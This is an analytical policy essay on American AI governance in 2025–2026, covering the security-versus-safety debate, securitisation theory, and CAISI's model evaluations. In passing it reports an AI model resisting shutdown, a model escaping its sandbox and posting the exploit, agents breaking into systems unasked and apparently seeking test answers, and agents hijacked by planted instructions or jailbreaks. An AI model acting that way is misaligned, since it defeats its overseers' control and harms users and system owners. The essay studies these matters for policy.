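Rules for catastrophic risk need to cover only the handful of companies whose models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, while laws against algorithmic discrimination cover any employer that uses software to sort applications. Hammond makes this point against a common free-market slogan that government should regulate the uses of a technology, not the technology itself. He says rules about use often cover far more of the economy, even though they sound modest, and gives the European Union's AI Act as an example. He thought identifying the leading laboratories by training compute was, as a temporary measure, "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", and he approved of using the Defense Production Act to make them disclose information.

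So Hammond and Ball both defended the central mechanism of Biden's order. In Hyperdimensional's *Here's what I think we should do*, written while the order was in force, Ball criticised the "nebulous and all-encompassing conception of AI safety" around which federal agencies were building a bureaucracy. But he counted the order's reporting requirements among its most important provisions. If Republicans repealed the order, he wanted a replacement that kept those requirements and raised the compute threshold over time. No such replacement followed, and the Action Plan that Ball later helped write did not include one.

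This history is a problem for anyone who uses narrow scope to separate security from safety. The reporting rule that both men supported was binding on developers and applied to few companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, also has a high compute threshold, and Ball supported the law while objecting to the threshold. Narrow scope distinguishes these measures from a general law on algorithms, but it doesn't distinguish a defence measure from a well-drafted safety law.

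A narrow rule must also be updated to stay narrow. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold catches more companies each year, which is why Ball wanted it to rise. He now expects compute thresholds to "age really poorly". A threshold based on hacking ability has a similar weakness, because a skill that distinguishes one model today may be common in cheap models two years later. Officials must then either raise the threshold or supervise a large part of the software industry. A rule for five companies can also have wide effects, because those five supply everyone else. The White House's objection over Mythos, for example, concerned one developer and the plans of dozens of its would-be customers.

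The argument is stronger as advice to people drafting rules. A law limited to catastrophic misuse and the most capable models gives officials less room to police speech or hiring on the pretext of safety. Conservatives who remember complaints about "misinformation" have reason to value that limit.

### What early rules might fix in place

Ball's remaining argument is that early rules are hard to change later, because companies and officials build around them. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told Rob Wiblin in an interview. His main example is open-weight models. If a few enormous companies end up with power over AI, freely available models might be the best counterweight, and an early rule that discouraged them would have helped cause the concentration its authors feared. Ball admits that open models might turn out to be terrible, but he argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose.

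He also gives a technical example. Today's models can't easily learn a new skill on the job. Engineers might solve this by giving a model an enormous working memory, perhaps 50 million tokens (short pieces of text), and leaving its weights unchanged. Or they might let it change its own weights as it works. He thinks governing the first kind of model would be much like governing models now. The second kind would keep learning from everything it met, and he expects that to bring a wholly different set of risks, so a rule written for one design could be useless for the other.

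Ball followed his own advice on California's bills. He opposed SB 1047, the 2024 bill on frontier models, partly because he thought its liability provisions were premature. Late amendments brought him closer to supporting it. About a month later, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. He concluded from it that much stronger abilities in coding and mathematics were coming soon, and he supported SB 53 the following year. He later said that little was lost by waiting, because no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented.

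That defence relies on luck as much as judgement. If disasters are rare, most years will pass without one, whether or not the precautions are adequate. The episode also shows that the warning may come late. A single release changed Ball's mind within weeks, whereas California took about another year to pass a law. Wiblin put it to him that a government that waits until the danger is visible may not have the staff or rules ready in time, and will have missed the chance to try out modest rules and correct them.

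*Radical Optionality* develops this reply at length, starting from much the same uncertainty as Ball does. It accepts that AI may bring changes on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years and that nobody knows what form they will take. But it adds that the institutions needed to govern such systems take years to build, so a government that wants to keep its options open must start early. This is a case for hiring experts and gathering information, not for banning things. The essay also recognises the drawbacks of strict precaution, such as pushing developers towards countries with less oversight. Charlie Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, similarly looks for a middle course between leaving developers alone and making them prove that their models are safe. Ball could accept much of this, since he says that "small things" are worth doing now.

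His warning also applies to the security measures. A hacking test carried out before release is weak evidence about a model that keeps changing its own weights afterwards. Officials may still be reluctant to abandon the test, and outsiders can't easily show that its benchmarks are out of date, because the benchmarks are secret. The June order declines to create a mandatory licence, which leaves more room for correction than a statute would. Still, someone who worries about early commitments has no obvious reason to limit that worry to measures labelled "safety".

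### Conservatives who want rules at home

Other conservatives also complain that AI risks are conjectural, but conclude that ordinary products should be regulated at home. *Beyond Safetyism*, published in American Affairs in August 2025, described existential risk, job losses and algorithmic bias as "almost entirely speculative" concerns. It recommended starting with harms that people can already see: students who stop learning to write, chatbots that invent facts, and lonely users who become attached to them. It proposed keeping children off AI systems unless a parent or teacher consents. This measure is not directed at a foreign enemy, yet the article justifies it with the same preference for known harms that Ball uses to justify defence.

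The article also responds to "enemy risk", its term for the claim that America can't afford domestic rules while it is racing China. The United States tightly controlled nuclear technology during a much more frightening arms race, the article argues. The government didn't let every entrepreneur with investors open a weapons laboratory, and it tested warheads over Pacific atolls rather than over states like Kansas. The article describes the atolls as empty, but the government moved the people of Bikini away before testing there. The comparison is also inexact, as the article admits, because software is much easier to copy and move than uranium. It still answers the claim that competition with an enemy rules out domestic controls. The article grants that its own proposal would do nothing about misaligned models or biological weapons.

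Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute goes further. In the Washington Examiner article *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026), published nine days after Ball's essay, he listed national security, child safety and loss of control together. He cited an experiment in which an OpenAI model resisted being shut down, and a test in which Mythos escaped its sandbox and then, unasked, posted details of the exploit online. Such laboratory tests show that this behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is. Thayer is a conservative who accepts national-security concerns, yet he used the tests to argue for domestic rules on transparency, accountability and fair access. He rejects "heavy-handed regulation", as nearly everyone on the right does.

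Thayer wrote for a series on the state's role in the economy, and the division over AI partly follows older disagreements on that subject. The Washington Examiner's *The Right Way Forward* (2026) lists writers from the Cato Institute, the Manhattan Institute and Advancing American Freedom who criticise tariffs, industrial policy or other intervention, and several from the Heritage Foundation and the America First Policy Institute who defend an active state. AI has unsettled some of these loyalties. The American Enterprise Institute, which has long championed free markets, has set up a council on AI ethics made up mostly of social conservatives. At the Dallas event, Allen called for government intervention against the AI companies. His opponent, the investor Joe Lonsdale, compared AI to the railways and suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind the complaints.

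Conservatives disagree about whether government should interfere with the AI market, and those who accept some interference disagree about what it should protect people from. Ball and Hammond are mainly concerned with catastrophe and the balance of power between state and citizen. American Affairs favours protecting children from companies selling them a product. Thayer and Allen distrust the companies more generally. The claim that defence is a different task from regulation is useful mainly to Ball and Hammond.

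### Whether expecting AGI calls for more than defence

Ball expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as digital human-level intelligence, to change how government itself works. He told Wiblin that adapting to such changes would be like writing a new constitution. A believer in limited government could support defence against AI misuse and stop there if AI were going to remain an ordinary tool, but Ball expects it to become much more than that, and the dangers he describes don't involve a foreign adversary. He said that OpenAI with a market value of $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us", and he can imagine a future in which a few people collect rents and most have little paid work left.

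Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* (2026) accuses classical liberals of inconsistency. They object to top-down plans for remaking society. Yet leaders of the AI industry say they are building something that may leave a permanent underclass, and many in the industry expect it to lead to a form of world government. The article argues that leaving the industry alone means accepting a top-down plan with a company in charge. Ball replied that he doesn't think a single world authority is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which people mostly didn't choose but which eventually left them better off. His reply addresses world government but is less reassuring about power and income, since he said in the interview that the first decades of industrialisation were "quite brutal".

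Hammond has worked on the political side of the problem for longer. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he complained that the safety debate dwells on AI's direct effects and neglects its effects on institutions. In the third part, he compared AI to the printing press, which helped cause civil wars and eventually strengthened the nation-state. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Justin Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) described two ways a free society could fail. AGI could give the state so much surveillance power that citizens can't restrain it, or make private actors so powerful that the state loses its authority.

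Defence against adversaries does little about either failure, and it may make the first more likely. Governments have repeatedly absorbed powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, by treating them as security matters, and Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the same for frontier AI. He warns that blind trust in the process could leave power permanently concentrated. The line between state and company is already less clear than a classical liberal would like. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, officials were reportedly discussing in June 2026 whether the government should take equity stakes in the big AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive had suggested giving it shares. A government with such a stake would profit from the models it was supposed to check.

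Someone can expect AGI without supporting everything on the safety advocates' list, because they might think rogue AI unlikely and trust a regulator even less than a laboratory. But it is hard to expect AGI, fear concentrated power as Ball and Hammond do, and still want only defence from government. Ball wants more than that. He proposes private institutions that would stand between the laboratories and the state in peacetime, and he supported SB 53, a domestic law that binds American developers. His remaining disagreement with safety advocates is over how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe by itself, and how much evidence of that the state should need before it acts.

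## The case that the security framing leaves safety out

Ball prefers security measures to broad safety laws because they are narrow. Other critics agree that the measures are narrow but consider this a flaw, though they disagree about what is missing. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) worries about disinformation, biological weapons and, in the long run, AI that nobody can switch off. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call existential risk speculative and are more concerned about unreliable AI in weapons systems and critical infrastructure. Abiri, Khlaaf and Myers West all think that talk of a race with China lets officials and companies avoid a public argument about how much risk to accept.

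### How something becomes a security issue

International-relations scholars have a theory of how this happens, called securitisation. Ole Wæver, a researcher in Copenhagen, sketched it in 1989 and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In the theory, an issue is non-political when neither government nor the public takes much interest in it. Once it becomes politicised, people argue about it under the usual rules and procedures, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains. It becomes securitised when people accept that it is an urgent threat to survival and that the usual rules no longer apply.

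In Baele and Thomson's account in *Securitization Theory*, someone with influence, such as a minister or a lobby group, declares that something people value is in mortal danger, says where the danger comes from and calls for emergency measures. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the government can do things that would normally be out of bounds. Wæver compared the declaration to a promise, because saying the words changes the situation. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, he writes that an official who uses the word "security" claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary".

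The theory leaves open whether the danger is real. But Wæver thought securitisation was often bad, because it gives the state a leading role and lets those in power use the threat for their own ends. He preferred to return issues to ordinary political bargaining.

American AI policy has been through these steps twice. In 2025 the danger was China, and the thing at risk was American leadership. Companies helped make the case. OpenAI told the government, in comments that Abiri quotes, that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Many of those making the case wanted fewer rules, although people who invoke a security threat usually want more power for the state. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the country would lose the race without it. The moratorium never became law, so in the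 theory's terms the attempt failed.

In 2026 the danger came from the models themselves, which hackers could use. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the government set up a classified testing scheme and later issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The testing scheme fits the theory poorly, because companies join it voluntarily. The directive fits better, because it was sudden and applied to one company. Baele and Thomson also describe later scholars who pay less attention to speeches and more to routine practices that can turn an issue into a security matter without any dramatic declaration. These practices include shared databases and specialist offices, and a secret benchmark for hacking ability also counts as one.

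This theory applies to safety advocates as well as their opponents. Many advocates also speak of threats to human survival, and Hendrycks and his co-authors urge governments to view AI through a national-security lens. Any objection to securitisation as a way to make policy therefore applies to safety policy made that way.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their paper is mainly about the use of foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks) in the armed forces and critical infrastructure. It begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr distinguished the risk that engineers estimate, such as how likely a reactor is to fail, from the risk that a society will tolerate, which the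 public and its representatives have to decide. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. A numerical limit like this gives people something specific to debate and lets engineers check whether a design meets it.

Starr also described two ways of adding up harm. One is a simple total, in which 365 people who each lose a day to injury count the same as one person who loses a year. The other counts the one person's loss as worse. He thought democracies used a mixture, while autocracies and armies leaned heavily towards the simple total. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the supposed arms race is pushing the United States in the same direction, and that AI companies are deciding how much risk is acceptable when they should only be estimating the risk.

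The paper calls this "safety revisionism" because companies keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change what the words mean. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The target is set first, and the strictest level in the paper's example allows a system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Google DeepMind's safety framework, by contrast, uses a safety case to help set the target, so the developer chooses the standard it will be judged by. Other companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they give no number and do not define catastrophe.

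The same objection applies to general tests of ability. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can identify military targets. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was supposed to produce a framework for evaluating foundation models in defence. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, it relied on capability evaluations and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Yet the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

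They think this damages security as well as safety. When armed forces use models closely related to commercial ones, an attacker who tampers with the training data or weights may compromise both. Low military standards can also spread to civilian systems such as energy and policing. Vice President Vance said in Paris that the AI future would be won by building things like "reliable power plants", not by "hand-wringing about safety". The paper points out that power plants are reliable because engineers worried about safety.

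Starr, however, proposed his limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, after helping to develop one of the bombs dropped on Japan. Rivalry did not prevent strict thinking about reactor safety, so rivalry alone can't explain loose standards for AI. Those standards are loose partly because nobody with public authority has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable. A government could make that decision in the name of either security or safety.

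The traditional method also works only when a system has a stated use. It suits a model that recommends targets, but not one that causes damage during its developer's own tests, before anyone has decided what it is for. Khlaaf and Myers West treat claims about models acting on their own as too speculative to verify, a position that became harder to maintain after the agent incidents of 2026. Their case is therefore stronger on what armies and utilities should buy than on what frontier developers should be required to do.

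### Trading safety for speed

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that each extra month of speed adds more to security than any near-term oversight could. He argues that this belief makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

One assumption is that a lead in AI lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a common exam of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3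 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models, leaks, and researchers who take their knowledge to new jobs.

These scores may make the two countries look closer than they were, because two models that both do very well on an exam will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work. The evidence also doesn't settle which policy is right. Sacks argues that having a rival this close rules out controls on American laboratories, while Abiri replies, in effect, that a lead of a few months isn't worth giving up safety for.

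Abiri admits that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year's lead were decisive, and some people expect AI that can improve itself to make such a lead decisive. He responds with the history of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology, where he thinks early rules gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. None of those technologies could design its own successor, so the comparison does little to settle whether a year's lead in AI would be decisive.

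The next assumption is that rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, although its supporters believe the drag is high. Against it, he cites a British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median time for the FDA to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and companies began paying fees to help fund it. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules are expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

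His examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is as fast as no regulation, which is what AI companies in the United States mostly have. One of his own cases suggests it is slower. To show that China regulates AI too, he mentions that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. If leads last only months, as he argues, that is a serious setback.

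The last assumption is that getting ahead brings more security than the rush takes away. Abiri tests it over three periods taken from the July 2023 Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In the near term, the dangers include disinformation that is cheap to produce. The remedies he discusses are labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms rank posts, and legal liability. These all regulate domestic companies, so a government that refuses to regulate at home makes foreign propaganda easier. Over the following one to three years, he expects AI to make biological weapons more accessible unless someone screens DNA orders and checks models before release. In the long term, he fears misaligned AI with control over military systems. Nobody could recall such a system after a failure, so the rules would have to be in place beforehand.

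This is a good argument against removing all the rules, but by mid-2026 American officials had already planned for DNA screening and early access to models. A government could accept everything Abiri writes about propaganda and biological weapons and still do nothing about misalignment, because those cases involve hostile people. Only his long-term case calls for rules against misaligned AI, and it relies on laboratory experiments and on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of a race between the United States and China.

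### Secrecy

Secrecy makes it harder to debate risk in public. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that corporate secrecy about how models work now combines with military secrecy about how armed forces use them. The June order extended secrecy to tests of civilian models. It directed security agencies to design a classified benchmark for hacking ability and determine who would fall under it, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*. The order gave no role to CAISI, the civilian testing office. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had also been told to take down its announcement of new testing agreements shortly after posting it.

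Without access to the test, outsiders can't tell whether it is any good, whether officials treat companies equally, or how much danger officials will accept. Some of the secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of the attacks a model can carry out would help criminals. But officials could still publish the abilities they test and the level they consider dangerous, just as an exam board publishes its syllabus and pass mark while keeping its questions secret. A company might then train a model to score just below that level, but the public can't debate the limit without knowing what it is.

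### Harms that don't threaten the state

Under Wæver's test, a problem is a security problem if it could determine whether a state survives as a sovereign state. A hiring program that marks down older applicants will never meet that test, however many people it keeps out of work. Biden's order included civil-rights provisions, but the June 2026 order's hacking threshold has no equivalent.

Starr's two ways of counting help show what this leaves out. Suppose many employers buy the same program and it rejects the same woman every time. Each rejection is a small harm, and the national total may look modest, but she has lost a year's work. A policy aimed at national catastrophes won't address that loss.

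The security framing is only one cause. Trump repealed Biden's order as part of a general attack on rules he considered onerous, and he might well have dropped its civil-rights provisions even without competition from China. Discrimination law still covers employers who use software. California's SB 53 also focuses on catastrophe, so people who care most about discrimination have a complaint against much of the safety movement as well as against security officials.

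### What security has brought

Defenders of the security approach can reply that it has produced tests, and that tests matter more than labels. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the leading laboratories have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". He thinks this makes it more important for government to be able to evaluate models itself. Security agencies also know things about weapons and hacking that a civilian regulator might not. CAISI's agreements already cover all five leading American laboratories.

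But those agreements are voluntary, and Congress has offered CAISI no more money than an earlier bill offered the AI Safety Institute. The June order directs new effort mainly to cyber defence, including grants for AI that finds software flaws and the hiring of more cybersecurity specialists. This could benefit ordinary people, such as patients whose hospital would otherwise close after a cyberattack, but the order does not fund research on misaligned AI.

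A body with "security" in its name can still study loss of control. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025, has documented models taking unsanctioned actions. This example is weaker evidence about the United States, where Horowitz sees a "talent exodus" and a policy that could change quickly with the president's views.

Returning AI to ordinary politics would also mean returning it to Congress, which has considered many AI bills and passed few. Someone who thinks the danger is urgent may reasonably prefer a flawed security measure now to a better statute that may never pass. To answer this, the critics need to show that security measures crowd out better laws. Their best evidence is the attempted moratorium on state regulation.

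### Claims that events can test

Abiri's claim about short leads is the easiest to check. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so researchers can count the months until a Chinese model matches its hacking ability. Kimi K3's coding result in July suggests a short gap in coding, but hacking is more relevant. If no Chinese developer had caught up after two years, Abiri's argument would look much weaker.

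Amodei's medium-term case relies on a forecast that is already due. He warned in July 2023 that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a sophisticated biological attack. An absence of attacks would not prove him wrong, since few people may want to try. A better test would be to give novices harmless laboratory tasks and compare those who have a current model with those who do not.

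The claim that good rules slow AI development only a little is harder to test. Researchers could compare how often companies released models before and after SB 53, but the technology and the competition changed over the same period. Whether the public should set the acceptable level of risk is a question of values, so no future event will settle it.

Khlaaf and Myers West predict that weak military standards will spread to civilian infrastructure. They would be right if regulators of power grids or aircraft began to accept general benchmark scores in place of evidence about a particular use. They also expect AI to cause serious mistakes in military operations. Outsiders will struggle to check this unless governments declassify more about how their armed forces use AI.

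## What government model tests measure and what they can compel

Critics and defenders of the security approach disagree about the value of government tests of new models. A test's value depends on what the testers do with the model and what the company has to do about the result.

### One model's route to release

No federal law requires an American company to show a frontier model to the government before selling it. The five largest laboratories, however, have agreements with CAISI that let officials examine their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

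The company gives CAISI access to the model, often a version with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part and comment through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The evaluators then share their findings with the company, which can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or do nothing, since NIST describes any product changes as voluntary. CAISI can test the model again after release, but it can't block the release or order a recall. NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but didn't say how many had led a company to change a product, which would be a better measure of what the tests achieve.

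Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts CAISI's testing with car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI runs comparable tests on AI models, but it has no power to set binding standards, and in June 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing its results.

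### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations are the best evidence of what its staff measure. The most detailed concern DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, because the Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of China's frontier models. CAISI did not need an agreement with the company because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in hacking and software engineering than the best DeepSeek model. Testers also planted malicious instructions to divert AI agents from their users' tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built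 on American frontier models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

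Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The comparison suited his case against relying on foreign AI, but that doesn't make the numbers wrong. Other researchers can rerun the public benchmarks on the published weights.

CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, CAISI adapted a method from exam design called item response theory, which places a student's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

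p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, giving each field equal weight. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and each extra 200 points of ability triple its odds of success. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. That gap multiplies the odds by more than twelve, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

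CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a science exam, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. On 285 difficult hacking challenges, they were 32% and 71%, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's figure from a subset of the results. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them afterward to make DeepSeek look bad. It also capped the amount of text a model could process in the hacking test, so an attacker with more money might get further with either model.

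An eight-month gap is short enough to support Abiri's view that American leads in AI don't last. The hacking scores give some support to people who think the lead is worth guarding while it exists.

Every result in the 2026 evaluation except the cost comparison measures how well a model did what testers told it to do. The 2025 evaluation also tested whether a model tended to obey a hijacker or repeat propaganda. CAISI can therefore test behaviour as well as skill. The behaviours it chose to test were ones that would help a criminal or a hostile government.

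### What the order of 2 June 2026 provides

A model that is good at hacking may now go through a separate review. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up this review and required them to consult the Secretary of Commerce through NIST's director. BGR lists that consultation and the shorter review period as the two notable changes from the May draft.

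The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model scores high enough on the classified hacking benchmark to count as a covered frontier model. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. This period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

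Officials and developers choose the trusted partners together, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them (Mondaq, 2026). Early access can be valuable because a bank with the model can look for weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200. A month earlier, the White House had opposed a smaller expansion.

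Section 3(c) of the order, the clause that Sacks praised, provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The law-firm summary in National Law Review (2026) calls this "an explicit prohibition on mandatory AI licensing", but the clause only stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence. They keep any powers they have under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves each department's legal authority. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company that thought the voluntary scheme had become a licence would have to sue under another law. When the government issued its directive to Anthropic ten days later, it relied on export-control law, which section 3(c) does not limit.

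Under the order, only people who use AI to break into computers face the threat of punishment. The order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting them under existing criminal laws. That covers an extortion gang that sends an agent into a hospital's records, but it fits poorly when a developer's own agent breaks in unasked, because nobody used the agent for that purpose.

The Congressional Research Service identifies other limits. The scheme may miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order relies on money that agencies already have. Collecting sensitive details about the most capable models also creates a new target for the spies the government is worried about.

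### What outsiders can no longer see

In the week after Trump signed the order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. CAISI continued testing internally. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

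The new scheme has been no more open. In August, a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it uses or when companies would begin using it. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

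CAISI also lost two directors in the same period. The White House asked Collin Burns to resign in April, days into the job, after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* notes that he took part in talks with Anthropic about restoring Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official indicated his appointment had always been interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run CAISI since then alongside his main job.

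In the autumn the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the order that replaced "artificial intelligence" in official language. Its budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press (AP) puts at about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's equivalent. Two former officials told the AP in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff will alter or mute the findings, while others think the connection could bring the office more prominence and money. With a small budget and no permanent director, the office isn't in a strong position to resist political pressure.

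Some of the office's methods are still public. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the office, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which on average answered about half the questions correctly, while the best managed about 67%. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they could do without it, and the office asked for public comment on the draft on 24 November. But outsiders can't see what the office has found in the newest American models or whether companies have fixed any problems.

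### What a model can do and what it will do

A model's propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use, including things nobody asked for. In a hacking benchmark, which measures capability, an evaluator tells the model to break into a computer and records whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, the evaluator instead gives the model an innocent task, such as tidying a database, in a setting where breaking a rule would make the task easier. The evaluator runs the task many times and counts how often the model breaks the rule.

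A low score on a capability test is reassuring about misalignment as well as misuse, because a model that can't break into computers won't do so on its own initiative either. But the order's review concentrates on models with high scores, and a high score doesn't show whether a model is misaligned.

Ruling out rare behaviour is also harder than proving ability, because one successful break-in is enough to demonstrate ability. If a model takes a forbidden action once in every 1,000 runs, an evaluator who watches 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the action even once. If customers run that model a million times a day, it will take about 1,000 forbidden actions a day.

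A model with its safeguards removed can stand in for a stolen copy, but it is a poor substitute for the product customers will use, because the safeguards may also affect how the product behaves when nobody is attacking it. A test of propensity therefore needs the version the company intends to release, ideally in a setting the model can't distinguish from real work.

Testers also have to check how an agent reached its answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked a flight may mark the task as correct even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had found the test answers they seem to have been looking for, a scorer who looked only at the results would have given them high marks.

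On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA defined this kind of behaviour in ten recommended practices for companies that train and test AI agents. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that "uninstructed" excludes anything an adversary told the agent to do. CAISI's hijacked DeepSeek agents were following an attacker's instructions, so they did not cause a control incident under this definition.

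So the NSA has helped write a definition of misaligned behaviour while also running a review triggered by hacking ability alone. The October practices are recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* presents them as progress on the Action Plan, which asked NIST to include AI in its existing guidance on responding to incidents. Companies may choose whether to send the agencies details of control incidents and near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, though other laws may require them to report a cyberattack.

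The government is more demanding about the AI it uses itself. A presidential memorandum of 5 June requires systems adopted for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service notes. Officials can't establish these qualities with a hacking benchmark, so they will need some tests of propensity for the systems they use.

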